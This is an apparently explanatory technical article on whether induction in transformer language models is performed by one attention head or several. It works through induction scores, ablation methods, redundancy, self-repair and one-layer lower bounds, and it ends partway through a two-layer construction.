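# Is induction in transformers the work of one attention head or of several?

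## What induction is, and what "one head" or "several heads" would mean

In research on language models, induction means completing a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the model predicts B. After a page about Mr Dursley, for example, it predicts "ley" after "Mrs Durs", and it would do the same with an invented surname that never appeared in its training data. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) traced this behaviour in very small models to components it named induction heads. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning, the general improvement in a model's predictions as the text before them grows longer.

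The induction head has since become a standard example of a model component whose job can be described in one sentence. The singular noun suggests that one component does that job. Whether this is true depends on what the job includes and what counts as one component doing it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Transformers are the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Dursley" may be split into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". The model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token in a learned table, the embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel and, in most models, an MLP, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately.

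None of these components overwrites the vector it reads. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running sum at each position is the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but every later component can read what earlier ones put there. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, with small details left out, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

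$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention heads and MLPs so far. After the last layer the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head usually works within 64 or 128. There is room for several pieces of information at the same position without much interference.

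Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the stream by a learned matrix. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the size of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The condition $j \le i$ means that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the product to the stream at position $i$. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what it adds to the stream from those positions.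 All heads in a layer read the same stream before any of them has added to it, so no head can use the output of another head in its layer.

### Induction in two steps

In the five-token text "D urs ley D urs", the right continuation is "ley". Before the first layer, position 5 holds the token "urs" and position 3 holds "ley", but nothing at position 3 records which token came before it. A head at position 5 that only matched its own token against earlier ones would attend to the earlier "urs" at position 2, instead of the "ley" at position 3.

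In the small models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a first-layer head called the previous-token head solves this problem. It attends from each position to the one just before and adds a record of that earlier token to the current position. Position 3 then holds both its own token, "ley", and a record that the previous token was "urs".

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Does the mark match "urs"? |
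|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | no |
| 2 | urs | after D | no |
| 3 | ley | after urs | yes |
| 4 | D | after ley | no |
| 5 | urs | after D | no |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5 it forms its query from the token "urs" and its keys from the marks, so the best match is position 3. The value at position 3 carries that position's token, "ley", and the head's output raises the logit for "ley". Since the matching works on whatever tokens are present, the same two heads can complete any pair A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

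The link between the two heads is called K-composition, in which an earlier head's output shapes the keys a later head uses to choose where to attend. Heads can also compose through queries or values. The table shows the minimal version. Some models also develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token, which lets the match cover more than one token. Models that carry position information in the residual stream can also use two heads in sequence in a different way. The earlier head finds the first "urs" and brings back its position, and the later head then attends to the position after that.

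The order matters because the marks must be in the stream before the induction head reads it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and theorists have since proved a precise version of this two-layer requirement.

### What counts as an induction head

Working out the algorithm from the weights is feasible in a two-layer model without MLPs but much harder in a large model. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token repeats, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

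The random tokens are meant to rule out behavior that only looks like induction. Even one-layer models contain heads that, at the fragment "R", attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". On ordinary text this is easy to mistake for induction, but it relies on learned statistics about which fragments belong to which names, and those statistics are useless on random tokens.

The usual measure of prefix matching is the induction score, also known as the prefix-matching score. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define it, for a block of $N$ tokens that appears twice, as the average attention from a token in the repeat to the token that came after its first occurrence. With $m$ counting places within the block, that is

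$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1} = \operatorname{mean}_{1 \le m < N}\; a_{N+m,\,m+1}$$

With a block of four, the sequence is $r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4 r_1 r_2 r_3 r_4$, and the sum covers positions 5, 6 and 7. Position 5 repeats $r_1$, so the attention that counts is the attention to position 2, where $r_2$ followed. For positions 6 and 7 the targets are positions 3 and 4. Position 8 drops out because the token after the first $r_4$ already belongs to the repeat. The score is then

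$$I = \frac{a_{5,2} + a_{6,3} + a_{7,4}}{3}$$

A head with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in those three places scores 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly over every position available to it scores (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3, or about 0.17, which is high for a head with no preference. Longer blocks lower this second score, to less than 0.001 with the thousand-token block that Bajaj and colleagues used.

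The number of induction heads a model appears to have depends partly on where researchers set the threshold for the score. Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores, with a clear group of heads far above chance but no natural cutoff at the group's edge. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) counts any head above 0.3 as an induction head, while *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) ranks all heads and takes the top few. The score also measures only attention, so a head can score well without copying anything. Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately and found that the two properties tend to go together.

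Literal repetition is also a narrow test. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) computes an induction score on ordinary text instead of random tokens. It describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The head matches a rhyme and then copies what came next, so a score that looks for identical tokens misses it.

The induction score also leaves out something more basic, the previous-token head that forms the other half of the circuit. In the four-token example, a perfect previous-token head puts all its attention at position 5 on position 4, at position 6 on position 5, and so on. Its induction score is exactly zero, although the induction head depends on it to find its target. The name "induction head" refers only to the last step of the chain, though usage has not always been so strict. Olsson and colleagues introduce the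 induction head as "a circuit" and later reserve the name for the second head of the pair. Barez and colleagues state that the induction head alone cannot produce the behaviour. So when somebody reports that "an induction head performs induction", it is worth checking whether they include the previous-token head.

### Four claims inside one question

Literally, "one head does induction" means that a single head does everything, from detecting that A came before B to predicting B when A appears again. Removing that head should abolish induction, and removing any other should leave it intact. The two-step algorithm is strong evidence against this in an ordinary transformer, because a head that reads only the raw tokens has no information about what preceded each one. Few researchers would defend the literal claim, though the phrase "the induction head" suggests it.

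A more plausible claim is that induction is carried out by a chain of one previous-token head and one induction head. Whether to call that localised or distributed is largely a matter of taste, since the behaviour depends on two identifiable heads and neither can produce it alone. Removing either head should destroy nearly all of the behaviour, provided the removal method lets the induction head's attention change when the previous-token information disappears. The two losses, measured separately, should then add up to about twice the model's total induction performance.

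*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports something close to this in small masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. In these models, previous-token and next-token heads in the first layer feed a copying step in the second. In a representative run, removing either kind of head did far more damage than removing any other first-layer head. The losses from the two removals can add up to more than the whole effect, because both disrupt the same copying step. The paper adds that the real circuit is slightly wider than this description.

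Several heads might instead do the same step in parallel. Induction would then be distributed in a different sense, because the heads would duplicate one part of the algorithm rather than divide the whole between them as in a chain. Large models have several heads that could work this way. For GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI whose smallest version has 144 heads, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the five heads that score highest for induction, which lie in three layers. Luger and colleagues found induction heads across all the layers of Claude Haiku 3.5.

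If such heads do the same work, removing one should reduce performance only a little, and the reduction can be much smaller than that head's share of the work. Suppose that five heads each add 3 to the logit of B, while 50,000 other tokens stay at a logit of 0. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, here B. It is about 10.8 nats with no induction heads and about 0.02 with all five. Removing one head raises the loss by only 0.25 nats, roughly 2 per cent of the reduction the five achieve together, although any one of them alone would achieve about 28 per cent. The increase is small because the other four heads already make B very probable, even if no other component compensates for the missing head.

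A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head does little. When Bajaj and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B repeat lists of letters in order, removing one head made almost no difference, and the models did clearly worse only as more heads were removed. They call the circuit "distributed", meaning that its induction heads are spread throughout the depth of the model.

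The chain and the parallel arrangement can also occur together. In the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues, one previous-token head feeds several induction heads. In such a model, removing the previous-token head should damage induction heavily, while removing any single induction head might do very little. The answer to "one or several?" may therefore differ between steps of the algorithm.

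The most radical possibility is that heads are the wrong units for describing the function. Barez and colleagues use the word "distributed" in this different sense. They hold that the computation is easier to understand as interacting features (directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for something) than as the work of isolated heads. A more specific version of the idea is attention superposition, in which several heads jointly perform one attentional function and each of them also serves others. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens, but they wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They did find one head with three unrelated behaviours, but this supports only half of the hypothesis, since a head can have several functions without sharing any of them with other heads.

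If induction were spread across heads in superposition, removing one head would remove part of it and probably harm unrelated abilities too. The loss of induction might be small, as it would be with parallel copies, so ablating a single head cannot by itself distinguish the two. With parallel copies, each head on its own attends from the second A to the earlier B and raises the probability of B. Under superposition, that pattern might appear only in the heads' combined output, and a search that examines heads one at a time could miss it.

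## How removing heads tests where a behaviour sits

Most of the evidence on where induction sits comes from removing heads and measuring how much worse the model predicts. Researchers remove a head temporarily by overwriting its output while the model processes a text, and the later layers run on the altered residual stream. The drop in performance depends on the head, but also on what replaces its output, how much of the rest of the model can change in response, and which other heads are missing.

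### What replaces the head's output

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with a vector of zeros, so the head adds nothing to the residual stream. This is simple, but it can remove too much, because part of a head's output may be nearly the same on every text and later components may rely on that part. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspected this when zero ablation gave them noisy results in GPT-2 small.

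Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes only what varies between the texts, so the choice of texts matters. They were studying how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Sentences of this kind always repeat one name, so an average over them would still carry the information that a name had appeared twice. The researchers instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar constant. The same problem arises with an induction head. Its average output over many repeated random sequences no longer singles out B, the token that should come next, but it may still carry a signal that the text is repeating.

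Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different text. The later layers then receive something the head does produce, but it may contain misleading information. If the other text repeated a different pair, C and D, an induction head's substituted output would raise the logit of D. The measured damage would then include both the increase for D and the lost support for B. Averaging over several substitutes reduces the noise. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took substitutes from 15 other prompts.

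All three methods can also change the scale of the residual stream. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the stream by a factor that grows with the stream's size, a step called layer normalisation. If the removed output pointed in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, the stream shrinks, the model divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for a last-layer head in the open model Pythia-160M, using the 2 per cent of tokens where the head did most to support the right token. The factor shrank in about 91 per cent of these cases under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been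 supporting it.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that such differences can determine which heads a study reports as part of a circuit.

### How fixed attention patterns hide an earlier head

A full ablation removes an earlier head's influence both on where later heads attend and on what they copy. In their main results, Olsson and colleagues used a method that leaves the influence on attention in place. This pattern-preserving ablation works as follows:

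1. Run the intact model on a text and store the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run the model on the same text again, with the output of the chosen head set to zero.
3. During this run, give every later head its stored attention pattern instead of letting it compute a new one. Its values still come from the altered stream.
4. Compare the model's loss in the two runs.

Suppose a researcher removes the previous-token head while the model reads "D urs ley D urs". Under full ablation, the induction head at position 5 has no record to match, so the model fails to predict "ley". Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head receives its stored pattern, which already points to position 3. It can still copy "ley" from there, because that token comes from the embedding and not from the missing head. The loss hardly changes, so the previous-token head appears to contribute nothing, even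 though the circuit needs it.

Full ablation and pattern-preserving ablation give identical results for an induction head in the last layer, because there are no later heads whose attention could change. In a circuit of one previous-token head and one induction head, pattern-preserving ablation would find only the induction head important, because it holds the attention of later heads fixed. Olsson and colleagues give results for full ablation in an appendix, but a count of the important heads in their main results includes only those that carry out the last step of induction. They also ran ablations only on small models. The compute required grows faster than model size, since a larger model takes longer to run and has more heads to remove one at a time.

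Researchers can also isolate one route by holding other parts of a model fixed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a two-layer model trained on an artificial matching task. They removed the outputs of all first-layer heads but kept the second layer's attention patterns and values as they normally were, so only the direct route from the first layer to the prediction was missing. Accuracy fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 per cent. The first-layer heads therefore contributed almost nothing directly to the answer. This does not show that the model can do without them, because the second layer was still using attention patterns that they had helped to form. Path patching, a more general technique from Wang and colleagues, alters a head's output only along chosen routes to chosen later components.

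### Single heads, kept heads and groups

Single-head ablation removes one head to test whether the model needs it when all the others remain. The keep-one test removes every head in a layer except one to test whether that head is enough. Group ablation removes a chosen set of heads together. These tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

Suppose that three heads in one layer add 10, 8 and 6 to the logit of the right token, while 999 other tokens stay at 0. If the right token's logit is $L$, its probability is

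$$p = \frac{e^L}{e^L + 999}$$

| Heads left in place | Logit | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 24 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| All but the strongest | 14 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| All but the middle one | 16 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| All but the weakest | 18 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Only the strongest | 10 | 0.957 | 0.044 |
| Only the middle one | 8 | 0.749 | 0.289 |
| Only the weakest | 6 | 0.288 | 1.246 |
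| None | 0 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

The strongest of the three heads reaches 0.957 by itself and the weakest only 0.288, and the model can only guess when all three are removed. Yet removing any one of them appears harmless, so single-head ablation would suggest that none matters. As with the five equal heads described earlier, this happens even though no head compensates for a missing one. Singh and colleagues, who ran both tests on their small models, warn that removals alone can lead researchers to dismiss heads that can do the job.

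The keep-one test can also mislead, because it shows only that a head is enough given the rest of the model. If a researcher removes all but one head from the layer that holds the induction heads, the previous-token heads in earlier layers keep working. A pass shows that the surviving head can perform the last step of induction without the other heads in its layer, but it may still need the earlier ones.

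The same caution applies to denoising, a related test that Makou and colleagues describe. Researchers take a text on which the behaviour fails and restore one component's output from a text on which it succeeds. For example, the successful text might be A B … A and the failing text C B … A. Restoring the induction head's output brings back the prediction of B. Restoring the previous-token head's output should also bring it back, because B's position is again marked as following A, which lets the induction head find it. Each head passes the test separately, although neither can perform induction alone.

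Group ablation needs a comparison, since removing dozens of heads will damage almost any behaviour. The simplest control is to remove a random set of the same size. Heads matter more in some layers than in others, so a stricter control also matches the number of heads removed from each layer.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* uses both kinds of control and shows that a control can mislead when it overlaps the group under test. It measures induction gain, the loss on a block of random tokens minus the loss on its exact repeat. In one model, the layer-matched control shared 222 heads with the group under test, so removing it was largely a second test of the same group. This destroyed 90.5 per cent of the gain, while removing a control of the same size drawn from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9 per cent.

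### When joint effects do not add up

Removing two heads together can do more damage than the two separate removals combined, or less. If $D$ stands for the damage from a removal, the interaction between heads $a$ and $b$ is

$$I(a,b) = D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b)$$

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a version of this formula that extends to sets of any size.

Suppose that induction lowers the loss by $G$ in total. If two heads are perfect substitutes, removing either one leaves the loss unchanged and removing both raises it by $G$, so the interaction is $+G$. If the heads form a chain in which both are needed, removing either one raises the loss by $G$. Removing both also raises it by only $G$, because removing the first already eliminates the behaviour, so the interaction is $G - 2G = -G$.

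The arrangement that the earlier discussion of small models described, with one previous-token head feeding several induction heads, is less straightforward. Call the previous-token head $P$ and let two interchangeable induction heads, $H_1$ and $H_2$, depend on it. Removing $P$ costs $G$ and removing $H_1$ costs nothing. Removing both costs $G$, so

$$I(P, H_1) = G - G - 0 = 0$$

$H_1$ can do nothing without $P$, yet their interaction is zero, which would normally suggest that they work independently. The redundancy between $H_1$ and $H_2$ hides the dependence. It appears if the researcher removes $H_2$ before testing the other two. Removing $P$, $H_1$ or both then loses the same amount, $G$, so the interaction is $-G$, as in any chain. Testing pairs of heads in an otherwise intact model can therefore miss a circuit with both sequential and parallel parts.

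Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. In the example with three heads, the effects on the logit add up exactly, to 24. Measured in loss, the three single removals raise the loss by less than 0.001 nats in total, while removing all three together raises it by 6.9, about 7,000 times as much. The whole discrepancy comes from converting logits into probabilities. Heads that only add to the same logit and never affect one another can therefore have a large joint effect on the loss.

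Redundancy also makes it hard to know whether a proposed circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that contains two full chains, either of which can do the task. A circuit that includes only one chain will reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly. A researcher can detect the omission by removing that chain from both the circuit and the model. The circuit then has nothing left, but the model can still do the task using the other chain.

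The researchers applied this test to their own circuit of 26 heads for the "Mary and John" task. The full model gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one. When they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads with the same function, this difference stayed similar in the circuit and the full model. But a search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap between circuit and model found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original difference. Removals that look sensible to a researcher can therefore miss the combinations of heads for which the circuit and model differ most.

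Makou and colleagues found a related problem in a task close to induction, in which a model reads "A B C D … A B C" and must predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using an automatic method that deletes connections between components whenever a deletion makes little difference. The circuits differed in their connections, even between repeated runs on the same kind of text. But when they tested the circuits on one another's texts, they found no reliable sign that the differences mattered. In every model except the smallest, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

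Their explanation is that redundant routes allow many connections to be removed one at a time with little effect, so small differences in the input can decide which ones the method deletes. Two studies that report different induction circuits for the same model may therefore have found different parts of the same redundant mechanism.

### Self-repair

In all these examples, removing one head does not change what the others do. In real models it sometimes does, and researchers call this self-repair when the change makes up for part of the loss.

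The first well-documented case came from the "Mary and John" study, in which Wang and colleagues had identified three heads in GPT-2 small, the name movers, that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When they removed all three at once, the logit difference between the names fell by only 5 per cent. They then looked for the heads that now had the largest direct influence on the answer, and called the top eight backup name movers. Four of these had already resembled name movers before the removal. Of the other four, two had copied both names equally and two had mainly copied "John", the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so trains it to work with parts missing.

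McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, that was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers one at a time. For each layer, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held constant. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the later layers' outputs can change in response.

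For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose the information the missing layer would have given them. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally push the top answer down, pushed it down less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The experiment removed whole layers, so it could not show whether later layers compensate in the same way for the loss of a single head.

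Rushing and Nanda took up that question on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of the models. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head was adding 0.5 to the right token's logit and its removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

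For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up for some of the effect of removing the head. This repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average. Even for the same head, it varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens it more than made up for the removal, so the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, with no other head or MLP doing anything different. If $S$ is the normalising factor before the removal and $S'$ the factor afterwards, then

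$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the normalisation factor shrinks so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2 per cent change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, though they regard this figure as rough.

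Another part came from what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a neuron in a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the definition above, this counts as 0.7 of self-repair, although no component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda also remark that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, but they describe this as an anecdotal impression and give no measurements.

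### Spare capacity or a reaction to the removal

If removing one head has little effect, the other heads may already have been contributing enough to produce the behaviour, or later components may have compensated for the loss. The removal alone does not distinguish these cases. In the example with three heads, removing the strongest leaves a logit of 14 and a probability of 0.999. In a different model, one head could supply the full logit of 24, while a later head supplies 14 only when the main head is missing. Removing the main head would also leave a probability of 0.999.

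Freezing the later components shows whether several heads were already active or a backup head took over after the removal. The researcher records these components' outputs in an intact run, then removes the head while holding the outputs at their recorded values. If three heads were already active, freezing makes no difference and the probability stays at 0.999. If there was an inactive backup, freezing keeps it inactive and the probability drops to 0.001.

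Gong and colleagues ran this experiment on the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference between the names from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backups contributed 0.57 directly in the intact model and 1.68 after the removal. When the researchers froze the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. So the backups provided spare capacity even in the intact model, and they also responded to the removal. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

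The reaction could still have been a general response to any serious disturbance. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far it shifted the model's output. These matched sets are a much more demanding control than a random set of the same size. For each set removed, they ranked all the other heads by how much more they mattered without it. A known backup outranked another head about 94 per cent of the time when the name movers were removed, but only about 40 per cent of the time when the matched sets were removed, where chance would be 50.

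Freezing has to be selective. If a researcher removes a previous-token head and freezes everything after it, the induction head still produces "ley" from the recorded run, so the previous-token head looks useless, just as it does under pattern-preserving ablation. Gong and colleagues avoid this by freezing only the suspected backups.

Freezing also leaves open what kind of reaction took place. A backup might switch on when another component fails, or it might respond in proportion to that component's signal all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by changing the signal in steps. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect. They moved these neurons gradually from their normal value to the value they take for the opposite answer. If $\lambda$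 is 1 at the normal value, 0 at the midpoint and $-1$ at the opposite value, the contribution of a later component was roughly

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

This held for 68 of the 81 later components they tested, and for 52 of those $\gamma$ was negative. For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and a $\gamma$ of $-2$ contributes $1 - 2 = -1$ in the intact model, which works against the answer. With the signal at the midpoint, it contributes $+1$. In an ablation study, this change would look like a backup switching on, although the component follows the same rule in both cases.

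In GPT-2's circuit for the "Mary and John" task, seven of the ten heads that the removal could affect fitted the straight line, all with a negative $\gamma$. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases an opposition that was already there. They add that zero, mean and resample ablation change the signal by different, uncontrolled amounts, so studies using different methods can report different amounts of repair for the same component. The evidence is good on their own task, where lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the values in between, but three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not fit and the paper did not test induction.

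Some opposition of this kind occurs even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of open models, each layer's output tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output on nearly every token. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about $-0.2$, where 0 means unrelated and $-1$ means exactly opposite. They also showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the layer before it. Removing a layer would therefore also remove some of the correction, which would make the damage look smaller. But the pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers found there.

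*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both released opposition and backup in one model, Pythia-410M. The study removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, while heads that normally lower the logit of a copied token almost stopped doing so. The study then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads did not compensate. Backup therefore seems to depend on more than the loss of direct input, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest account in which one mechanism explains all self-repair.

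There is little evidence on self-repair for induction. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads, including induction heads, and measured repair by freezing other heads one at a time. Their ranking of likely backups agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. This gives some reason to think that later heads sometimes compensate for the loss of induction heads, but it doesn't show how much.

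Layer order limits such repair, because a head's output can change only in response to changes in earlier layers. Two of the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 small are in layer 5, and the other three are in layers 6 and 7. Removing any one of the five therefore cannot change the output of another head in layer 5. If that head compensates for the loss, it does so with output it was already producing.

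## Theory of how many heads and layers induction needs

The order of layers determines which heads can do induction. In an ordinary transformer, a head in the first layer cannot pick out the right position to copy from. Theorists have proved that a one-layer model can do induction only if its size grows with the length of the text, whereas two layers with one head each are enough.

### What a first-layer head can compare

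Before the first layer, the residual stream at each position holds that position's token and, in some models, the position itself. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, before the softmax, is therefore

$$s_{i,j} = q(x_i, i) \cdot k(x_j, j)$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two tokens. The token at position $j-1$ does not appear in this formula, although, as Olsson and colleagues point out, it is the token an induction head has to match.

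The right continuation of "A B C D A" is B, and the right continuation of "C B A D A" is D. But B and D occupy the same positions in both texts, so a first-layer head at the last position gives each of them the same score in both. If it attends more to B than to D in the first text, it also does so in the second.

This argument concerns where a single head attends, but a one-layer model could also use its MLP to perform induction. Its heads could copy many tokens and their positions into the residual stream at the last position, and the MLP could then compute which token followed the earlier A. With a wide enough residual stream, the model could collect the whole text in one vector and compute anything from it. Any proof that one layer is not enough must therefore limit the size of the model.

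### The lower bound for one layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved such a limit. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token, or a blank symbol if there is no earlier copy. Take a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves the task for all texts of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

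$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$.

The bound holds even if queries, keys and values can be any functions of a token and its position, and the model can apply any function to the result at each position. Adding a larger MLP after the attention heads therefore does not avoid the bound. The main restriction is that rounding the model's internal numbers to $p$ bits must not change its answers.

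The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number that says which of those bits he wants. Only Alice can send a message. She needs at least $k$ bits, because with fewer she would have to send the same message for two different strings, and Bob would get a wrong answer wherever the strings differ. The transformer gives them the following method:

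1. Alice and Bob jointly define a text of length $n = 2k + 1$. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 in the other odd positions, and the text ends with another "?".
2. Induction on the final "?" returns the token after the earlier "?", which is Bob's bit. If Alice has 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the text is "0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?" and the answer is 1.
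3. At the final position, each head computes a weighted average of the values at all positions. Alice can work out the contribution of her own positions without Bob's help, because the scores there depend only on her bits, their positions and the final "?".
4. For each head, Alice sends the weighted average over her positions, which takes $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of their total weight. Bob adds the terms for his positions, finishes the model's computation and reads off the answer.

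Alice's message takes at most $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$, and it must contain at least $k$. Since $k = (n-1)/2$,

$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The third step works because a first-layer key contains no information about the preceding token, which is also why the head could not tell "A B C D A" from "C B A D A". In a second layer, the key at each of Alice's positions could depend on the symbol Bob placed just before it, so Alice could not compute her contribution alone.

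*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of methods for building transformers by hand, concludes from this theorem that no one-layer transformer can compute induction if its size doesn't depend on the text's length. For a particular model and length, the bound can be quite weak. The small models that Olsson and colleagues trained had 12 heads per layer, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and room for 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is $12 \times 768 \times 16 = 147{,}456$. Even with $C$ set to 1, which is stricter than the proof allows, the bound requires $hmp$ to be at least only about 4,096. The theorem therefore does not rule out induction in a one-layer model of that size, although the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads.

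Other one-layer models have also done badly in practice. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) trained models on sequences of characters in which each "trigger" character was always followed by the same character, chosen afresh for each sequence. After a trigger's first appearance, a one-layer model predicted the next character correctly about 55 per cent of the time. A two-layer model with one head per layer reached over 99 per cent when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95 per cent when they varied. Bietti and colleagues suggest that a single attention layer may have trouble with three-way interactions, such as the one in induction between the current token, the token to be copied and the token before that.

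### Two layers with one head each

Adding a second layer sharply reduces the required size. If the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols, a two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and a precision proportional to $\log n$. For a text of a million tokens, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, while the one-layer bound is proportional to $n$ itself.

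Bietti and colleagues give an explicit construction with one head per layer, based on using matrices as lookup tables. If the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ are nearly orthogonal to one another, the matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top$$

stores the pairs $(u_i, v_i)$. The product $v_j^\top W u_i$ is close to 1 when $u_i$ and $v_j$ belong to the same pair and close to 0 otherwise. The construction needs three such tables:

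- The first layer's key matrix pairs each position with the one before it, which makes the first head a previous-token head.
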